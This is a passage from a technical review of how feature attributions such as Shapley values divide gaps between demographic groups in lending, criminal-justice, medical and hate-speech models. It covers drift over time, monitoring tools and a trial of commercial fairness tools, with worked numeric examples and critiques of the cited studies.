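Hwang and colleagues studied individual explanations, but the same problem affects gap shares. Suppose a lender's model adds 2 points per year of age, everyone in group A is 48 and everyone in group B is 42, so the share for age is 12 points. If the lender then records age in ten-year bands and uses 45 for everyone in their forties, the share drops to zero, although the applicants are the same. If the lender also retrains the model, some of the 12 points may reappear under an input related to age, such as years in the job. An operator who changes a field's coding should recompute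 the earlier months' shares with the new coding.

### Five ways to divide one gap

Amri-Jouidel and colleagues tested how much the shares depend on the formula. They also used the census income data, but kept only age, years of education, weekly working hours and marital status as features. Their model averaged the predictions of five classifiers, and they tested it on 30 percent of the people. They measured the gap as the difference between men's and women's true-positive rates, the share of people earning more than $50,000 whom the model identified as high earners. Their published values imply rates of about 84 percent for men and 60 percent for women.

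They divided this gap of 24 percentage points in five ways. The Shapley value and the Equal Surplus value were described earlier, and the Consensus value is their average. The Solidarity value spreads each feature's contribution over all the features already present when it joins. The least-squares prenucleolus assigns credit so that the amount each set of features achieves beyond its members' total credit is as equal as possible across sets.

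| Feature | Equal Surplus | Shapley | Consensus | Prenucleolus | Solidarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 40.9 | 21.5 | 31.2 | 20.5 | 13.1 |
| Weekly hours | 10.9 | 14.1 | 12.5 | 14.4 | 8.7 |
| Education | −7.6 (n.s.) | 3.4 (n.s.) | −2.2 (n.s.) | 3.8 (n.s.) | 4.2 |
| Marital status | −20.1 | −14.8 | −17.5 | −14.6 | −1.9 (n.s.) |

The figures are percentage points of the gap, and a positive figure means the feature widens the gap in men's favour. Each column adds up to 24.1 apart from rounding, and "n.s." marks shares not significant at the 5 percent level. The Solidarity figures are twice the published ones because that rule divides only half the gap when there are two groups.

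All five rules attribute a significant part of the gap to age and weekly hours. Under four of them, marital status significantly narrows the gap. Education has a significant share only under the Solidarity value, and whether it widens or narrows the gap depends on the rule. By majority vote, age, hours and marital status contribute to the gap and education does not.

The rules agree much more on direction than on size. Age accounts for 13 points under one rule and 41 under another. An operator could still use any of the rules to decide what to investigate first, since age has the largest positive share in every column.

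The vote is less informative than five independent results would be, because the Consensus value is an average of two of the other values and the prenucleolus is within about a point of the Shapley value for every feature. The result for education is also uncertain. Amri-Jouidel and colleagues checked their formula for the margin of error by resampling the test data 1,000 times. For education under the prenucleolus, the formula gives a 95 percent interval from −1.3 to 8.9 points, which includes zero, while resampling gives an interval from 1.0 to 6.7. They also report a discrepancy for education under the Equal Surplus and Consensus values, and attribute it mainly to the small number of high-earning women in the test data, 501 compared with 2,862 men.

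Marital status narrows the gap in Amri-Jouidel and colleagues' analysis, but Begley and colleagues found that it widened the gap considerably in the same census data. Several differences between the analyses could explain the change in sign. Begley and colleagues compared the average scores of all men and women, included the relationship field, which overlaps with marital status, and filled in missing features from other rows. Amri-Jouidel and colleagues compared only high earners, left out the relationship field, and trained a new classifier for every set of features. A claim that marital status causes a gap therefore means little without the measure, the list of inputs and the method.

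### Shares after fairness training

Developers can train a model to have a smaller gap, and the features' shares of the gap show how the new model achieves this. Begley and colleagues left their census model unchanged and trained a second network to produce a correction, which they added to the census model's output. Shapley values are linear, so each feature's share in the corrected model is its share in the original plus its share in the correction.

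The corrected model had almost no gap, but its shares were not close to zero. Marital status and other features still favoured men, and the shares for sex and relationship almost exactly offset them. The simulated lender had this kind of cancellation by design, and here it occurred in real data. The correction reduced accuracy modestly. The best corrected model with a gap of at most 0.1 was right for 84.7 percent of people, and the best with a gap of at most 0.01 was right for 83.0 percent.

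Amri-Jouidel and colleagues used a different correction, adjusting a finished model's predictions to equalize error rates between groups. This reduced the gap in true-positive rates from 24 points to 2.4, which is not significantly different from zero. Their published values imply that the rate fell from 84 to 69 percent for men and rose from 60 to 66 percent for women. After this correction, every feature's share was below 1.5 points under all five rules, and none was significant.

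They present these small shares as evidence that the method recognises the absence of unfairness. But the method computes the shares from a separate classifier for every set of features, and shares this small suggest that they corrected each of those classifiers. If every classifier treats the groups equally, every share is zero by construction.

Anderson and Visweswaran (2025), in *The Effect of Enforcing Fairness on Reshaping Explanations in Machine Learning Models*, asked how much fairness training changes the order of the features. They used three datasets: hospital records of feverish children, to predict urinary tract infections; records of patients on blood thinners, to predict major bleeding; and the COMPAS records of criminal defendants, to predict reoffending. For each, they trained four kinds of model with and without a limit on the equalized odds difference between Black and non-Black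 people. They ranked the features by their average absolute SHAP values and compared the two rankings with Spearman's rank correlation:

$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Here n is the number of features and dᵢ is the number of places that feature i moved. A value of 1 means the two orders are the same, and 0 means they are unrelated. The infection data have seven features, so swapping two neighbouring features lowers ρ from 1 to 0.96.

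| Model | Infection (7 features) | COMPAS (9 features) | Bleeding (210 features) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| Random forest | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.93 |
| XGBoost | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.95 |
| Neural network | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.91 |

The order changed least in logistic regression and most in neural networks. It sometimes changed by different amounts for different groups. In the random forest for COMPAS, the correlation was 0.72 for Black defendants and 0.87 for other defendants. In the neural network for bleeding, it was 0.92 for Black patients and 0.76 for other patients.

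Anderson and Visweswaran describe many of the rankings as significantly different, but their test does not support this. It tests whether two rankings are unrelated, and they treat a failure to rule that out as evidence of a difference. With seven features, the test can fail to rule it out even when the rankings are similar. One correlation they mark as a significant difference is 0.89, which three swaps between neighbouring features would produce. With 210 features, a correlation of 0.76 is easily enough to rule out unrelated rankings, although many features must have changed rank, so the correlations are more informative than the test.

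The limit on unfairness reduced the share of infections that the neural network detected from 53 percent to about 1 percent, so the network's correlation of 0.61 compares a working model with one that almost never predicts an infection. For bleeding, three of the four models were at least 98 percent accurate and caught nearly all cases, which is surprisingly good for an event that affects 2.3 percent of patients. The size of the test set is consistent with copying the rare cases until both outcomes were equally common and then splitting the data. If so, copies of the same patient could be in both the training and the test data, and the apparent lack of effect of fairness training on these models would be weak evidence of what would happen with new patients.

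The study also has no comparison with ordinary retraining, which can reorder correlated features too. Average absolute SHAP values measure how much a feature moves predictions overall, so a feature could keep its rank while its share of the gap changed from positive to negative.

### Identity words in hate-speech detection

In text, researchers can measure unfairness towards an individual directly, by replacing a word that identifies a group and seeing whether the prediction changes. Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*, used this to test attribution methods on models that detect hate speech in online comments. For each comment, they measured how much the model's predicted probability changed when, for example, a reference to Black people became a reference to white people. They then correlated these changes with the attributions to the identity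 words. A method with a high correlation can flag biased predictions without any swapping.

The experiments covered 16 variants of attribution methods on several models. The table shows some of the results for race from BERT, a language model trained for this task, and Qwen3-4B, a larger model given only instructions.

| Method | BERT | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion (remove the word, take the size of the change) | 0.66 | 0.26 |
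| Integrated gradients, vector length | 0.57 | 0.25 |
| Integrated gradients, average | 0.45 | 0.04 |
| Plain gradient, vector length | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.21 | 0.02 |

Occlusion has an advantage because removing an identity word is very similar to replacing it. KernelSHAP, which estimates Shapley values from a sample of feature combinations, did poorly on both models.

Integrated gradients appear twice because a language model represents each word as a long vector of numbers, and the method produces one attribution for each number. Wang and colleagues combined these attributions either by averaging them or by taking their Euclidean length, which ignores signs. The length was better at flagging biased predictions, especially for Qwen3-4B, but it cannot divide a gap between groups into shares because only the signed values add up to the change in the prediction.

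Wang and colleagues tried to rank models by fairness, using attributions from a small validation set to predict each model's fairness on a separate test set. The predictions were no better than chance for gaps in accuracy, false-positive rates and false-negative rates. The attributions may not be the only cause, since the gaps measured on the validation set did not predict the gaps on the test set either. Some attribution methods ranked the models reasonably well by the effect of swapping identity words, but none consistently matched the simpler approach of swapping the words in the validation set and measuring the effect directly.

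Attributions were more useful during training. In one experiment, a penalty on the integrated gradients of identity words reduced BERT's gap in false-negative rates between comments about Black and white people from 8.9 to 2.1 points, while accuracy fell from 79.0 to 78.0 percent. But when Wang and colleagues chose the penalty strength that best balanced accuracy against the gap in false-positive rates, that gap rose from 1.0 to 3.3 points. Integrated gradients also became worse at flagging biased predictions in models trained with gradient-based penalties, so an auditor of such a model needs a different method.

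A small study tested whether people can use attributions to spot bias. Six annotators rated 48 comments, half classified by BERT and half by Qwen3-4B. They saw which words had influenced each prediction and rated how much it seemed to rely on racial bias, from 1 to 5. Wang and colleagues compared these ratings with the measured effect of swapping the identity words. The correlation was 0.43 for occlusion without signs, 0.34 for occlusion with signs and 0.25 for KernelSHAP. The study did not include integrated gradients. Annotators found explanations from a method that multiplies each input by its gradient easiest to interpret, but the correlation for that method was only 0.12. With 48 comments, even the best result is imprecise, with a 95 percent interval of roughly 0.17 to 0.64.

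### Guessing the group from the attributions

A lender cannot test for unfairness by swapping words, because an applicant's sex is related to the rest of the application. *Beyond Demographic Parity* instead uses the test for equal treatment described earlier, in which a classifier predicts a person's group from the attributions. The analyst trains the model on one part of the data, unless the model is already in use. The analyst then trains the classifier on the attributions for a second part and measures how well it separates the groups on a third. If its predictions are significantly better than chance, the analyst explains the classifier to see which attributions it relied on.

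The measure of success is the AUC, the probability that the classifier gives a randomly chosen member of one group a higher score than a randomly chosen member of the other. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. Earlier tests of this kind used accuracy, which is misleading when the groups differ in size. About 67 percent of the people in the census income data are men, so a classifier that always guesses "man" is right about 67 percent of the time, but its AUC is 0.5.

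The test can detect differences that gap shares miss, such as when a feature's attributions have the same average in both groups but vary more in one, provided the classifier is flexible enough. However, the AUC does not measure how much a feature contributes to the gap. Suppose one feature adds 1 point to the score of everyone in group A and nothing to anyone's in group B. The classifier can identify the group perfectly from this feature's attributions, so the AUC is 1, although the gap share is only 1 point. A second feature has a gap share of 20 points, but its attributions are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 40 in each group, so its AUC is only 0.64. An operator who used AUC to choose what to fix would start with the first feature, even though it contributes much less to the gap.

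## Experiments with data that change over time

Most experiments on public datasets use records from a single period, but an operator usually needs to explain why a gap between groups changed, for example from 35 points last month to 65 points now. Dividing that change among input features takes one more calculation, because the applicants, the model, and the relation between inputs and outcomes can each change, sometimes at once.

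### Dividing a change in a gap

In the two-input credit example, the score is 600 + 2 × income in thousands − 30 × late payments. Suppose group B's average number of recorded late payments rises from 1.5 to 2.5, and nothing else changes. The lender then retrains the model, and the weight on income rises from 2 to 3.

| Stage | Income's share | Late payments' share | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 20 | 15 | 35 |
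| Group B's late payments rise | 20 | 45 | 65 |
| The lender retrains the model | 30 | 45 | 75 |

The whole increase of 30 points is attributed to late payments. The last 10 points are attributed to income, but they come from the model because nobody's income has changed.

The two causes are easy to separate here because they affect different features. Suppose instead that retraining raises the penalty for a late payment from 30 to 40 points. Late payments' share of the gap then rises from 0.5 × 30 = 15 points to 1.5 × 40 = 60, and changes in both the records and the model contribute to the rise of 45.

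| Order of the changes | Due to the records | Due to the model |
|---|---|---|
| Records first | 30 | 15 |
| Model first | 40 | 5 |
| Average of the two orders | 35 | 10 |

Group B loses 30 points for its extra late payment under the old penalty and 40 under the new one. The difference of 10 is an interaction, which exists only because both the applicants and the model changed. *Decomposition scheme matters more than you may think* (2021), a paper on the formulas economists use for such problems, shows that changing one factor at a time assigns the whole interaction to one of the two factors, depending on the order. Averaging the two orders splits it equally. With two factors, this average is the Shapley value, as *Do covariates explain why these groups differ?* (2026) notes for the related problem of comparing two groups. To calculate it, the lender needs the gap shares for all four combinations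 of old and new applicants with the old and new model, so it has to keep the old model and the old applications.

Averaging the two orders can hide a disagreement between them. Suppose group B's income rises by 12 thousand, its late payments rise by 1, and retraining raises the income weight from 2 to 3. Under the old model, the change in applicants widens the gap by 30 − 24 = 6 points. Under the new model, it narrows the gap by 36 − 30 = 6 points. The average is zero, the same result as if the applicants had not changed. The lender should therefore look at both orders before it reports the average. *Do covariates explain why these groups differ?* warns of the same reversal between groups.

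A lender that knows when it retrained can also use the order of events, which matters for judging a new model. Liu points out that in Cook County's southern suburbs, favourable drift between reassessments had already produced part of the improvement that the reform might have achieved. Anyone who compared the new values with the old ones as they stood on their first day would wrongly credit that part to the new model.

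Changes in shares are also noisier than the shares themselves. With 100 applicants in each group and a standard deviation of 30 points, the late-payment share has a standard error of 4.2 points. The difference between two months' shares has a standard error of 4.2 × √2 = 6.0 points, so a change of less than about 12 points could be chance.

Shares show which feature is behind a change but not which kind of applicant. *ShapShift* (Bewley, Amoukou and colleagues at J.P. Morgan, 2026) divides a change in a model's average prediction among changes in the make-up of the population. Suppose a decision tree gives 600 points to people without a job, 650 to employed people with low incomes and 700 to other employed people. In group B, employment falls from 80 to 70 percent, and the proportion of employed people who have low incomes rises from 50 to 60 percent. The group's average score falls from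 660 to 649. Averaged over the two orders in which these changes can be applied, lower employment accounts for 7.25 of the 11 points and lower incomes among the employed for 3.75. If group A has not changed, the gap between the groups has grown by the same two amounts.

For a model with many trees, the method describes the change with one tree and reports how much that tree leaves unexplained. Bewley and colleagues tried this on a breast cancer model with 100 trees, comparing cases from January 1989 with later ones. The average predicted risk fell by 0.253, of which the best tree left 0.4 percent unexplained and the worst left 31.2 percent. The best tree attributed most of the fall to one change in the mix of cases. But another tree might leave almost as little unexplained and point to a different subgroup, so an operator should compare several good trees.

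### Outcomes that change while applications stay the same

Each feature's share of a gap in average scores depends on the model, the baseline and the applicants' inputs. If a recession makes more of group B default but the same kinds of people apply, none of these changes, so the shares stay the same until the lender retrains the model.

Error rates do change. In the version of the example where half of group B scores 700 and half scores 610, a lender with a cut-off of 660 approves 50 of every 100 applicants from the group. Before the recession, 45 of the 50 approved applicants would repay, as would 30 of the 50 refused. After it, only 35 of the approved applicants would repay.

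| Group B | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Gap in average score from group A | 35 | 35 |
| Shares of income and late payments | 20 and 15 | 20 and 15 |
| Approval rate | 50% | 50% |
| True-positive rate | 45 of 75 (60%) | 35 of 65 (54%) |
| False-positive rate | 5 of 25 (20%) | 15 of 35 (43%) |

The features' shares of the score gap among people who repay also change, because the outcome determines whose attributions are averaged. Repayers in group B averaged 1.2 late payments before the recession and 1.38 after it, which adds 5.5 points to the late-payment share. The lender can detect this change only once it knows who repaid.

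Mougan's thesis, *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions*, uses a linear example to show that attributions from a fixed model cannot reveal a change in how the outcome depends on the inputs. It suggests training a second model once new outcomes arrive and comparing its attributions with the first model's. In one simulation, the outcome changed from x₁²x₂ to x₁x₂², plus noise. Statistical tests on 50,000 people found a difference in the distributions of the attributions, but not in those of the inputs, outcomes or predictions. A lender would have to wait for loans to mature before running this comparison.

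### Splitting a fall in accuracy

An analyst who has outcome data can also ask how much of a fall in accuracy comes from changes in the inputs and how much from changes in their relation to the outcome. Suppose a model is correct for 90 percent of applicants with steady jobs and 60 percent of the others. The share of applicants with steady jobs falls from 80 to 60 percent, which lowers overall accuracy from 84 to 78 percent. The model's accuracy for people with steady jobs also falls to 80 percent, which lowers overall accuracy to 72 percent. Each change accounts for 6 points of the 12-point fall.

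In *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies*, Feng, Singh and colleagues (2024) make this split with real data. They first change basic traits such as age and sex, then the other inputs, and finally the relation between inputs and outcome. They use this fixed order instead of averaging over orders. In the example, the reverse order would attribute 8 points to the outcomes and 4 to the inputs.

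At the second level, they use Shapley values to divide the second and third parts among features. A feature's value is the proportion of the variation in the accuracy change across different kinds of people that a change in that feature would explain. It is therefore closer to the R² of a regression than to a share of the gap in percentage points of accuracy.

They applied the method to two models:

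| | Hospital readmission | Public health insurance |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on | General patients | Nebraska |
| Applied to | Heart-failure patients | Louisiana |
| Accuracy | 70% to 53% | 84% to 66% |
| Main source of the fall | Inputs | Relation of inputs to outcome |
| Leading features | Two diagnoses linked to substance use | Annual income |

In the hospital experiment, comparing averages helped little because almost every input differed significantly between the two populations. The decomposition narrowed the search to two diagnoses. Clinicians found this plausible, since more than 80 percent of the hospital's heart-failure patients reported current or past substance use. But even with 3,750 records from each population, the confidence intervals were too wide to tell which diagnosis mattered more.

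A developer can reweight the old training data to resemble the new population if the inputs are responsible, but needs new outcome data if the outcomes are. Feng and colleagues compared populations rather than dates, but the same calculation works for comparing last year's applicants with this year's.

### When more people in one group default

A rise in defaults can have the opposite effect on the fairness measures. Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*, consider a group whose base rate changes, meaning the proportion with a given outcome, while people with each outcome look the same as before. Suppose fewer women repay, but women who repay still resemble earlier women who repaid, and women who default still resemble earlier women who defaulted. The approval rate is then

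$$\text{approval rate}=\pi\cdot\mathrm{TPR}+(1-\pi)\cdot\mathrm{FPR}$$

where π is the proportion who would repay and TPR and FPR are the true-positive and false-positive rates. The last two stay fixed, because they describe people with a known outcome. The equalized odds difference therefore stays the same and the approval rate moves.

In the first lender's April figures, 75 percent of women would repay. The lender approves 46 percent of the women who would repay and 14 percent of those who would not, or 38 percent of all women. If the proportion who would repay falls to 65 percent and those two approval rates stay the same, the overall approval rate for women falls to 34.8 percent. Men's approval rate is 50 percent, so the gap widens from 12 to 15.2 points and the adverse impact ratio drops from 0.76 to 0.70, but the equalized odds difference is still 0.14. The proportion of approved women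 who repay also falls, from 91 to 86 percent, so a lender that compares groups on that figure would see a change too.

The shares of the score gap also change. In the two-input credit example, 75 percent of group B repay. If that falls to 65 percent, the gap grows from 35 to 43 points, with income's share rising from 20 to 23.2 points and late payments' share from 15 to 19.8. An analyst who saw only these shares might look for two faulty fields, when the only cause is that more of group B default. The shares within each outcome would rule out faulty fields, since they have not changed.

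| What changes | Gap in average score and its shares | Equalized odds difference |
|---|---|---|
| Only the relation of inputs to outcomes | Stay the same | Usually moves |
| Only the base rates, with repayers and defaulters each looking as before | Usually move | Stays the same |
| Only the inputs, with their relation to outcomes fixed | Usually move | Usually moves |

Asiaee and Aryan also prove that a useful model cannot keep the groups' approval rates equal under two sets of base rates unless the groups' base rates change in one particular ratio. That ratio depends on how well the model separates repayers from defaulters in each group. They remark that identical changes in both groups are enough to keep approval rates equal, but their formula does not support this. In the April example, a fall in the base rate from 75 to 65 percent in both groups lowers men's approval rate by 4 points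 and women's by 3.2.

The approval formula can also be used to estimate π. A lender that knows the rates of 46 and 14 percent from older loans, and now approves 34.8 percent of women, gets 65 percent without waiting for repayments. But this estimate relies on the assumption about resemblance. If a broken income field lowered women's approval rate to 34.8 percent, the lender would get the same estimate even though women's repayment had not changed.

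Their experimental results closely match the theory. In artificial data, the equalized odds gap stayed around 0.03 however far the base rates moved, while the gap in approval rates rose from near zero to more than 0.2. With census income data, the gap in the share of people predicted to be high earners was 0.149 when they set the two groups' base rates to 20 and 25 percent, and 0.216 when they set them to 8 and 45 percent. However, they created these changes by resampling people within each outcome, which guaranteed that the theory's assumption held. The results confirm the formulas but don't show how often a real recession changes base rates this way.

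They also corrected the approval gap by setting a separate cut-off for each group. In the artificial data, this lowered the gap from 0.106 to 0.020 but raised the equalized odds gap from 0.029 to about 0.15. A lender that equalizes approvals after base rates change can therefore create an error-rate gap that the change did not cause.

### Monitoring the attributions

An operator who does not observe outcomes can still monitor whether the model uses its inputs as it did before. *Explanation Shift* (Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues, 2023) adapts the test for equal treatment by replacing the two groups with two periods. The method trains a classifier to distinguish the attributions of new applicants from those of older applicants held out of the model's training data. If the classifier succeeds, its weights show which features' attributions have changed.

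Testing attributions can reveal changes that checking each input separately misses. In one simulation, the outcome is the product of two inputs plus noise, and each input averages zero. When the correlation between the inputs rises from 0 to 0.2, the average outcome also rises from 0 to 0.2, and by symmetry each input accounts for half of the increase. Each input's own distribution stays the same, so tests on the separate inputs detected nothing in 50,000 people, but tests on the attributions detected a clear change. If the correlation rose only in group B, a gap of 0.2 would open between the groups even though neither input's distribution had changed.

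The method also does not flag changes that do not affect the model's predictions. Mougan and colleagues consider a shift in an input that has no influence on the prediction. A test on the inputs detects the shift, but the attributions stay the same.

The attribution-based method has little advantage over simpler methods for detecting change. In Mougan's thesis, its AUC had a correlation of 0.99 with the size of a growing change in how the inputs were related, compared with 0.97 for the distance between old and new predictions. In another experiment, a growing fraction of the new data came from an ethnic group absent from the training data, and the correlation was 0.98, compared with 0.99 for a plain test on the inputs. A score that compares only the ranking of features did much worse, at 0.81 with XGBoost and 0.37 with logistic regression. The main benefit of the attributions is that they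 show which features are involved.

Mougan's thesis also tests the method on US census data. It trains an income-prediction model on 2014 data from California, then applies it to 2018 data from each state and Puerto Rico. The 2018 attributions differed least from the original ones in California and most in Puerto Rico, where the difference came mainly from place of birth.

Pooling all groups weakens the test for monitoring a group gap. Suppose one group makes up 10 percent of applicants in both periods, and a fault completely changes its attributions but no one else's. The AUC still cannot exceed about 0.6. An operator should therefore run the test separately within each group. Even then, the test measures how recognizable a change is, so the operator needs the gap shares to see how many points the change adds to the gap.

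### Stable rankings and rising false positives

The weakness of rankings is central to a study that seems to count against attributions. Zafar, El-Sharif and Khan, in *FMMO* (2026), trained a random forest to predict reoffending, then added random noise to age and race in the COMPAS records of criminal defendants. A false positive here is a person the model wrongly predicts will reoffend.

| False-positive rate | Protected group | Other group | Difference (points) |
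|---|---|---|---|
| Original data | 37.84% | 10.17% | 27.67 |
| Weak noise | 44.50% | 13.23% | 31.27 |
| Strong noise | 70.39% | 36.17% | 34.22 |

With strong noise, the rate rose by 32.55 percentage points for the protected group and by 26 for the other. Zafar and colleagues report that this did not show in the SHAP ranking, since age was not among the top five features before or after. They conclude that an auditor who relied on stable explanations would approve a model that had become discriminatory. However, whether the disparity grew depends on the measure, since the difference between the groups' rates rose by 6.55 points but their ratio fell from 3.7 to 1.9.

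Their ranking uses average absolute SHAP values, so a feature can keep its rank while its share of the gap changes sign. Suppose that in the credit example the groups are the same size, everyone has their group's average values, and average late payments rise from 1.0 to 1.5 in group A and fall from 1.5 to 1.0 in group B. The average absolute SHAP value stays at 7.5 points for late payments and 10 for income, so the ranking doesn't change. But late payments' share of the gap goes from 15 points to −15, and the gap shrinks from 35 points to 5.

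The experiment did not compute gap shares, so it is not evidence that they would have missed the problem. An analyst who knew who reoffended could divide the false-positive gap itself among the input features, since the method of Amri-Jouidel and colleagues applies to any difference in such a rate. The shares would have added up to 27.67 points before the noise and 34.22 after it. Nobody has tested on these data whether the extra 6.55 points would have been attributed to age and race.

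The ranking was not always stable either. When a second, stronger kind of noise was added to the COMPAS data, the random forest's top three features stayed the same, but only one kept its rank. In data on crime in US communities, the same kind of noise lowered the model's AUC from 0.90 to 0.81, and only one of the top three features remained in the top three.

In a consumer survey, by contrast, the milder noise left both the ranking and the model's AUC almost unchanged. Zafar and colleagues count this as a failure to detect drift, while Mougan and colleagues would count it as correct, because the change in the inputs hardly affected the model. For an operator with limited time, it is better not to flag such changes, provided that someone also checks the data for faults.

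*FMMO* is a monitoring system that combines SHAP rankings, a small decision tree that imitates the model, a test for input drift, and an accuracy estimate based on the model's confidence. It raised an alert in all 22 reported runs, but every run included a change in the data, so the results do not show how often it raises false alarms. Zafar and colleagues acknowledge the risk of too many alerts.

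### A simulated recession

John (2025), in *Fair and Explainable Credit-Scoring under Concept Drift*, tests a credit model on lending data for 2015 to 2024, with a simulated recession in 2020 and 2021. Unemployment rises from about 5 to more than 15 percent, and the default rate rises from about 15 percent in 2015 to more than 23 percent in 2024. John retrained an XGBoost model each year on all earlier years and tested it on the next one.

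The gap between racial groups in the rate of positive predictions ranged from about 0.01 to 0.03, and the gap in true-positive rates from 0.01 to 0.08. Both gaps changed most during the recession, when income and employment status also became more important to the model. The model and the borrowers both changed every year, so these figures combine the effects of the two changes. Running each year's applicants through the previous year's model would have separated these effects.

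The models also flagged very few people. Their F1 score, which combines the proportion of defaulters a model catches with the proportion of its warnings that are correct, was generally below 0.07. If the warnings were at least as accurate as random guesses, the models caught fewer than about 5 percent of defaulters. When a model predicts that almost everyone will repay, the gap in its predictions is almost certain to be small. A cut-off closer to what a lender would use could show a much larger effect of the recession.

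John tested three ways of adapting SHAP to drift. The most consistent one replaced the fixed baseline with a sliding sample of recent applicants, which made the ranking of features more stable from year to year. John also credits this version with lowering the racial gap by 0.026 without any loss of AUC. But changing the baseline does not change the model's predictions, so the reduction must come from the group-specific recalibration that accompanied the new baseline.

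A sliding baseline is also a poor choice for tracking gap shares, because in most models it changes the shares even when everything else stays the same.

### Old models and new applicants

In *FEAMOE*, Sharma, Henderson and Ghosh (2023) trained neural networks to predict who received a loan, one for each year from 2007 to 2017, using 100,000 real US mortgage applications per year. They tested every network on applications from 2016 and 2017. In general, the older the training data, the lower the accuracy and the larger the gaps between men and women in approvals and error rates. Training on a sample of the same size drawn from all the earlier years did not help.

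To remedy this, they propose a model made of several simple ones, called experts. A gating network decides how much weight each expert gets for each applicant, and developers can add experts as new data arrive. In their tests, this approach kept group gaps smaller than updating a neural network did. They also give a fast formula for the model's Shapley values, which averages the experts' attributions using the applicant's gate weights.

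That formula can produce shares that do not add up to the gap, because it treats the gate weights as fixed although they depend on the applicant's inputs. Each applicant's attributions add up to the score minus a weighted average of the experts' baselines, and the weights differ between applicants. If the gate relies on different experts for men and women, the baseline does not cancel when the two groups are compared. Sharma and colleagues propose the formula for explaining individual predictions. To divide a gap, an operator should compute the attributions for the whole model, including the gate.

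Updating a model does not reliably narrow gaps between groups. *Emerging algorithmic bias* (2025) used 1,739,666 surgical cases from hospitals run by the US Department of Veterans Affairs. The study trained models on 2013 data to predict death, pneumonia and readmission within 30 days, then checked them by race and sex every quarter from 2014 to 2023. Gaps between groups drifted both in the original models and in versions updated to keep overall performance steady. Updates sometimes closed a drifting gap and sometimes made it worse, and they could also widen stable gaps. A hospital that updates a model to restore its overall accuracy therefore has to measure the gaps again.

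## A trial of commercial tools on consumer credit records

Several companies sell software that lists the inputs behind a group gap in a lender's model. In 2022 FinRegLab, a nonprofit research organisation in Washington, and researchers at Stanford's business school tested tools from seven of them on the same models and credit records. Blattner, Stark and colleagues (2023) give the full results in *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, and their 2022 workshop paper with the same title summarises the main one. In 2023 they knew of no other public, independent evaluation of such tools in consumer lending.

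The companies were Arthur, Fiddler, H2O.ai, RelationalAI, SolasAI, Stratyfy and Zest AI. Their results appear under code names that change from one part of the trial to the next, so readers cannot tell how well a particular company's product did or compare its results across tests.

### The applicants and the models

One of the three national US credit bureaus supplied records of 50 million people from 2009 to 2017. The researchers selected people from these records who had applied for a credit card between November 2011 and May 2012, using more than 300,000 to train the models and a similar number to test them. The models predict whether a person will default on a card or go bankrupt within 24 months, which about 15 percent did. The training sample had no outcome for 45 percent of applicants, mainly because card issuers had refused them, so the models learned only from people who got a card.

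Each person had 652 features, such as late payments, balances and credit limits. The bureau required the researchers to hide the names of some features from the companies, so their staff could not use their knowledge of credit to judge whether those features made sense.

The records do not include race, so the researchers inferred it from names and addresses. They compared people they classified as Black or Hispanic (the minority group) with those they classified as non-Hispanic white (the majority group). Classification generally required an estimated probability of at least 0.8. A Black applicant with a common English name in a mostly white area could easily fall short of that, so the groups in the trial may differ more than the real groups do.

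The researchers built four models, and four of the companies contributed six more. The adverse impact ratios in the table use a cut-off at which each model predicts that 5 percent of approved applicants will default. The standardised mean difference is the gap between groups in average prediction, divided by the standard deviation of the predictions.

| Model | Features | AUC | Adverse impact ratio | Standardised mean difference |
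|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 44 | 0.820 | 0.66 | 0.57 |
| Small neural network | 44 | 0.802 | 0.68 | 0.56 |
| XGBoost | 652 | 0.871 | 0.73 | 0.57 |
| Large neural network | 652 | 0.860 | 0.81 | 0.55 |
| Six company models | 20 to 1,306 | 0.844 to 0.871 | 0.68 to 0.73 | 0.56 to 0.58 |

These gaps are probably larger than those in models that lenders use, because lenders test and revise a model many times before they adopt it. Part of the gap reflects a difference in recorded default rates, which were 22 percent in the minority group and 13 percent in the majority group.

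### How the tools chose ten features

The companies received each applicant's group and had to list the ten features that contributed most to the gap in each model. Six companies took part, and some sent two lists. The researchers added three lists from open-source tools, for a total of eleven.

Most of the tools did not compute gap shares. They combined two facts about a feature, how much the model relies on it and how closely it is related to the group. The six lists that used SHAP did this in several ways:

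- The researchers' own version ranked features by their correlation with the group, then picked the ten with the largest average absolute SHAP values.
- One company trained a second model to predict the group and multiplied each feature's SHAP importance in that model by its importance in the credit model. Two other lists used variants of this method based on the adverse impact ratio.
- Two lists ranked features by the size of their gap shares, one for the predictions and one for yes-or-no decisions.

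Two open-source lists used other measures of importance instead of SHAP. LIME approximates the full model with a simple one fitted around each applicant, and permutation importance measures how much accuracy falls when a feature's values are shuffled. The last three lists used no measure of importance. One contained the features that best predicted the group. The other two came from removing or averaging out a feature's extreme values and recalculating the gap.

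In a linear model, multiplying a feature's correlation with the group by its importance gives almost the same ranking as the gap share. If r is the correlation, |φ| averaged over applicants is the importance, p is the fraction of applicants in the minority group and G is the gap share, then

$$|r|\times\overline{|\phi|}=k\sqrt{p(1-p)}\;|G|$$

The number k depends only on the shape of the feature's distribution and is about 0.8 for a bell curve. The relation holds because the feature's standard deviation appears in the denominator of the correlation and the numerator of the importance, and cancels. But the product loses the sign, so it does not show whether a feature widens or narrows the gap.

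In a nonlinear model, the rankings can differ completely. Suppose a model subtracts 60 points from the score of anyone whose oldest account is less than two years old, and otherwise ignores account age. A fifth of each group loses the 60 points. Among everyone else, the oldest account averages 20 years in one group and 12 in the other. Account age is related to the group and important to the model, so a tool that combines the two facts would list it. But its gap share is zero, because equal fractions of both groups lose the same number of points.

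The trial compared lists of feature names and did not measure how many points each feature contributed. It also reports no separate results for the two lists based on gap shares. It therefore tested whether such tools point to relevant features, and it provides only indirect evidence about the accuracy of gap shares.

### Equalising a feature across the groups

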